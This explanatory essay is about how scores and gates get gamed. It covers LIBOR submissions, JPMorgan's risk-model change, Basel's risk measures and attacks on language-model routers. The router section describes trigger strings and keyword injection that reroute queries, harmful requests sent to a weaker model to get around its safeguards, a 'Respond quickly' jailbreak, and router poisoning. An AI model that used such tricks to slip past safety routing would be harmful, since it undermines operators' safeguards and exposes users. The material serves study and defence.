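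Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training questions helped more in the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts. With 10% of the questions checked this way, accuracy stayed stable through the longer training, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The logarithm may help explain why so few checks were enough. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an unchecked question gains about 0.1 points, while a wrong solution to a checked question can lose nine points if the probability falls to 0.0001. This method needs questions whose answers someone can verify. Those are much harder to find for open-ended tasks, where developers most depend on reward models.

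## Records from systems in use: interest-rate benchmarks, bank risk limits and model routers

In most of the experiments, researchers could compare a manipulated score with a known right answer. Records from banks and AI services usually don't allow that comparison, but they show what people tried when they had money at stake.

### LIBOR and the trimmed mean

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used it to calculate interest payments. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. When the US dollar panel had 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight.

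LIBOR was a trimmed mean, so one extreme submission couldn't distort it much. An adversary would have needed five of the 16 banks (31%) to move it without limit, but the traders who tried to manipulate it needed only small changes.

Suppose the submissions are 4.01%, 4.02% and so on up to 4.16%, each one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) above the last. The middle eight average 4.085%. If the bank at 4.05% submits a very high rate instead, its submission joins the discarded top four, the 4.13% submission moves into the middle eight, and the average rises by one basis point to 4.095%.

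| How far the bank at 4.05% overstates its rate | Rise in trimmed mean | Rise in median | Rise in plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 basis points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 basis points | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95 basis points | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |

Trimming limits the effect of a large lie but doubles the effect of a small one, because each surviving submission counts for an eighth of the result instead of a sixteenth. The median is no better against small lies. A bank needs to overstate its rate by only 8 basis points to raise the result by one basis point, which is worth $250,000 on a $10 billion position that pays three months' interest.

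Banks can move the result further by colluding. If the two lowest banks both report very high rates, the result rises by two basis points, and if four banks do, it rises by four. If a fifth bank joins them, there is no limit to how far the result can rise.

In June 2012, the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million, and US authorities imposed larger penalties. The Authority had found at least 257 requests from traders, starting in 2005, for submissions to LIBOR and its euro equivalent that would benefit their trading positions. Some of these passed on requests from traders at other banks. In December, regulators found that UBS traders had also used brokers to influence other banks' submissions. The attack budget was therefore one bank's submission plus any others a trader could influence.

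Barclays also understated its borrowing costs during the financial crisis, because a high submission could make the bank look weak. Trimming offers little protection if most of the panel has the same motive. If all 16 banks understate their rates by 20 basis points, the trimmed mean, the median and the plain mean all fall by the same amount.

The messages prove that traders asked for false submissions, but not how far LIBOR moved. Banks were estimating the rate at which they could borrow, often without a real loan to compare, so nobody knows what the honest submissions would have been. In 2022, a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank's submissions were false. Small lies help an adversary because trimming doesn't remove them and they may fall within the range of honest answers.

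The main US replacement for LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is a median weighted by the size of each loan. The bigger change is that the rate is calculated from more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans a day. Anyone trying to move it has to make real transactions at unfavourable prices, whereas a false LIBOR submission cost nothing unless someone noticed.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

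JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. These derivative trades, known as the "whale trades", lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report on them in March 2013.

The gate was a limit on value at risk, here the 95% quantile of the loss over one day. According to the Senate report, the Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit of $95 million in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new model, which an analyst in the office had developed, and the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the portfolio hadn't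 become any safer. During the first quarter, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

JPMorgan's own investigation found errors in the spreadsheets behind the new model. One formula should have divided each change in a market rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error therefore halved the measured volatility. It may not account for the whole drop in value at risk, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways.

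In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

This case is better evidence that it matters who controls the model than that value at risk is a poor measure, though people often cite it as a failure of value at risk. An error that halves every simulated loss also halves the mean loss, the standard deviation and the expected shortfall, so a limit on any of these would have loosened just as much. The size of the final loss doesn't show that value at risk failed either, because the losses built up over months, while value at risk covered a single day and left out the worst 5% of outcomes.

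The record is less clear about intent. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed operational errors. The Senate report quotes emails in which staff expected the new model to lower reported risk and pressed for its approval. Both accounts can be true, because an office that has just exceeded its limit has far more reason to check a model that raises its reported risk than one that lowers it, so errors that lower the figure are more likely to survive.

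We also cannot prove from the record that a correct number would have stopped the trading. According to the Senate report, the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. A gate gives little protection, even when its summary is accurate, if people can override it or raise its threshold.

### The Basel Committee's change of risk measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its rules for trading risk used 99% value at risk. In May 2012, the Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, mainly because value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the quantile. It adopted expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in its 2016 standard.

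The new level keeps the capital requirement about the same for ordinary portfolios. If losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the 99% value at risk is 2.33σ above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34σ above it. With heavier tails, the expected shortfall exceeds the value at risk by more. It is 11% higher for Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of market losses.

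Embrechts and colleagues use the term *solvency gap* for the difference between a bank's real risk and the risk it believes it has. The gap matters to a regulator because the bank sets aside capital only for the risk it believes it has.

The new measure narrows this gap for plan A, the trader's bet. If the bank mistakes a 1.1% chance of losing $1,000 for a 0.9% chance, the 99% value at risk falls by $1,000, but the 97.5% expected shortfall falls by only $80, from $440 to $360. But $360 is also much less than the $900 that a 99% expected shortfall would give, because the worst 2.5% of cases includes more cases without a loss.

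The obvious objection to expected shortfall is that it is sensitive to outliers. In 2013, the Committee suggested that the 97.5% level would often reduce this sensitivity. It does compared with 99% expected shortfall, but not compared with 99% value at risk, the measure the Committee was replacing. If one false loss of 10σ enters a set of 1,000 normally distributed values, the 99% expected shortfall rises by about 0.77σ, the 97.5% expected shortfall by 0.32σ, and the 99% value at risk by only 0.037σ.

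Another objection is that expected shortfall is harder to check against experience. To test a 99% value at risk, a supervisor counts the days on which the loss exceeded it, and expects two or three in a year of 250 trading days. To test a 97.5% expected shortfall, the supervisor must judge an average over about six days, which one extreme loss can dominate. The Committee therefore kept value at risk for *backtesting*, the comparison of a model's forecasts with later results. But the count shows only how often losses exceeded the quantile, not by how much, so a bank that wants to understate its risk can still pass with a model that gets the quantile right and understates the worst losses.

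The adversary here is a bank that arranges its portfolio or its model to hold less capital. How far it can go depends on its freedom to trade and the leeway supervisors allow in modelling. The Committee's decision doesn't prove that banks exploited value at risk on a large scale, or that they will find expected shortfall harder to exploit. The same package of rules changed how long banks must assume it takes to sell their positions, and made each trading desk qualify separately to use its own model, so if trading losses fall, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

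### Model routers

A *router* sends each query to one of several language models, usually to save money on easy questions. It chooses before any model has answered, unlike the cascade attacked in *Forced Deferral*. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, a service with 8 million users and 400 models, for more than $8 billion. Many of those users presumably pick a model themselves, so fewer than 8 million probably rely on automatic routing.

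A common design estimates the probability that an expensive model would give a better answer than a cheap one, and uses the expensive model if this probability reaches a threshold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, attacked four open-source routers of this kind:

- A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, estimates the probability directly.
- A matrix-factorisation router predicts a quality score for each model and converts the difference into a probability.
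- A similarity router looks up the most similar past queries and checks which model people preferred.
- A router built on Llama-3-8B predicts how the cheap model's answer would score from 1 to 5, and reports the probability of a score below 4.

The adversary puts a short string of words, called a trigger, in front of the query. In the strongest attack, the adversary can see the router's probability and keeps the changes that move it in the direction the adversary wanted. These triggers added about 46 characters. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that half of the normal queries went to each model. The table shows the results for school mathematics questions, with changes in probability given in percentage points and averaged over all queries.

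| Router | Cheap-model queries sent to the expensive model | Change in probability | Expensive-model queries sent to the cheap model | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | +27.8 | 74.2% | −10.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | +86.8 | 94.8% | −37.2 |
| Similarity | 89.6% | +1.6 | 71.4% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | +32.7 | 10.4% | +0.5 |

The attack redirected about 90% of the similarity router's queries, although it hardly changed the router's probability. The router's probabilities for different queries must lie very close together, so a tiny shift moves most of them across the threshold. An owner who looked only at the change in probability would wrongly conclude that this router was the safest.

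Raising the probability was easier than lowering it for all four routers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strange string of words makes any query look more complicated. On two other question sets, trying to push the Llama-based router towards the cheap model sent more queries to the expensive one.

A weaker attack used readable triggers that GPT-4o wrote after studying difficult queries. On the mathematics questions, it redirected between 41% and 90% of the cheap model's queries to the expensive model. Zhang and colleagues describe this adversary as having no access to the router, but they selected the difficult queries using the same four routers they attacked. The results may therefore overstate what an attacker without router access could achieve.

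Needlessly sending a query to the expensive model wastes the owner's money but usually improves the answer. The opposite error, sending a query to the cheap model when it needs the expensive one, can be dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the matrix-factorisation router with harmful requests, 92% of those meant for the expensive model went to the cheap one, which had weaker safeguards. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%, compared with a rise from 45% to 52% for the BERT router.

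They also cite a commercial case in which a user got GPT-5 to answer a harmful request by putting "Respond quickly" in front of it. The suspected cause is that the router switched to a faster, less secure model, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the router or the model's own safeguards failed.

### Commercial routers without an attacker

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three of the open-source designs and two routers from Amazon's Bedrock service. Many of their questions, such as multiplying 61 by 18, were so simple that a cheap model could answer them as well as an expensive one. The table shows the share of queries that each router sent to its stronger model.

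| Router | Simple maths | Simple coding | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 70% | 32% | 69% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 64% | 30% | 10% |

The open-source routers seem to have learned to classify maths and code questions as hard, even when they are simple. Amazon's routers did better on simple code but still sent most of the simple arithmetic to the stronger model. There were only about 50 simple questions each for maths and coding, and the pairs of models differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

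A router that responds to the topic is easy to manipulate. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to queries about writing, science and role-play, 98% of routing decisions changed on average. This attack needs no access to the router and no search for a trigger. Kassem and colleagues don't give separate results for each router, so the figure can't be applied to Amazon's router.

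The broadest test of commercial routers involved no attacker. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) ran 800 benchmark questions through six commercial routers in 14 settings. It compared each router with a random choice between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set to match the router's cost. None of the routers beat the random choice. In 13 of the 14 settings, the router was significantly less accurate, by 1.4 to 10.5 percentage points, and in the other the difference was within the margin of error.

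The routers' choices hardly depended on difficulty. The study measured this with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is 1 if harder questions always go to more capable models and 0 if there is no relation. The highest value was 0.18. At that value, when two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability, the harder one got the better model only 59% of the time. In five settings, the routers also tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, although those questions were generally harder.

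Part of the explanation is that developers judge routers by accuracy for a given cost. Suppose two models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂, and each answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(θ − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). The gain from using the stronger model is

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d).$$

If the two models have abilities of 2 and 0, using the stronger one raises the chance of a correct answer by 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both usually fail. A router that maximises accuracy on a budget therefore has little reason to send the hardest questions to the best model. It also benefits from saving the expensive model for short answers, which cost less. Whether these choices count as misrouting depends on what the owner wants. Wang and colleagues think users would want the better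 model to attempt the hardest questions anyway, but they present this as a judgement.

The study comes from a company, Fastino Labs, and its benchmark questions may not resemble what customers ask. The strength of the two comparison models also matters, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Opus 5 at 4% of the cost. That leaves little to gain from a router, or from attacking one just to get more accurate answers.

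### Defences for routers

Zhang and colleagues tested five defences against attacks that sent simple queries to the expensive model. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over three attack methods.

| Defence | BERT router | Matrix-factorisation router |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% |
| Block text that a language model finds improbable | 47% | 47% |
| Prompt-Guard, a filter for malicious prompts | 4% | 4% |
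| Llama-Guard, a filter for unsafe content | 50% | 46% |
| Majority vote of all four routers | 100% | 100% |
| RerouteGuard, a filter trained on these attacks | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting didn't help because the same trigger usually fooled most of the routers at once. It made the matrix-factorisation router slightly worse, because the other three routers outvoted its occasional correct decisions.

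Blocking improbable text stopped many of the garbled triggers but almost none of the readable ones. Prompt-Guard stopped nearly all the attacks but also flagged nearly all the normal queries. Llama-Guard did about as well as random guessing, as expected, since the triggers contain nothing unsafe.

RerouteGuard compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. It did well partly because its training data included other triggers made by the same three methods. When Zhang and colleagues designed triggers with full access to both a router and the filter, 26% to 32% of the attacks succeeded. The filter also misclassified about 4% of genuinely difficult queries. If one in 1,000 difficult queries were an attack, the filter would block about 40 legitimate ones for each attack it stopped.

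*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends keeping the user's text away from any router that can relax its own rules, and having the router rely instead on information the application controls, such as the declared task type and the customer's account level. The paper also warns that an attacker could poison a router that learns from its own past decisions by submitting many queries to influence the next round of training.

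Random routing gives stronger protection because a query's wording cannot change a random choice, and it did not reduce accuracy in the test by Wang and colleagues. Its remaining weakness is that users can resubmit a query. If the expensive model gets 20% of queries, a user who submits the same question five times has a 67% chance of reaching it at least once. None of these studies measured how often real customers try this or any other way of manipulating a router.
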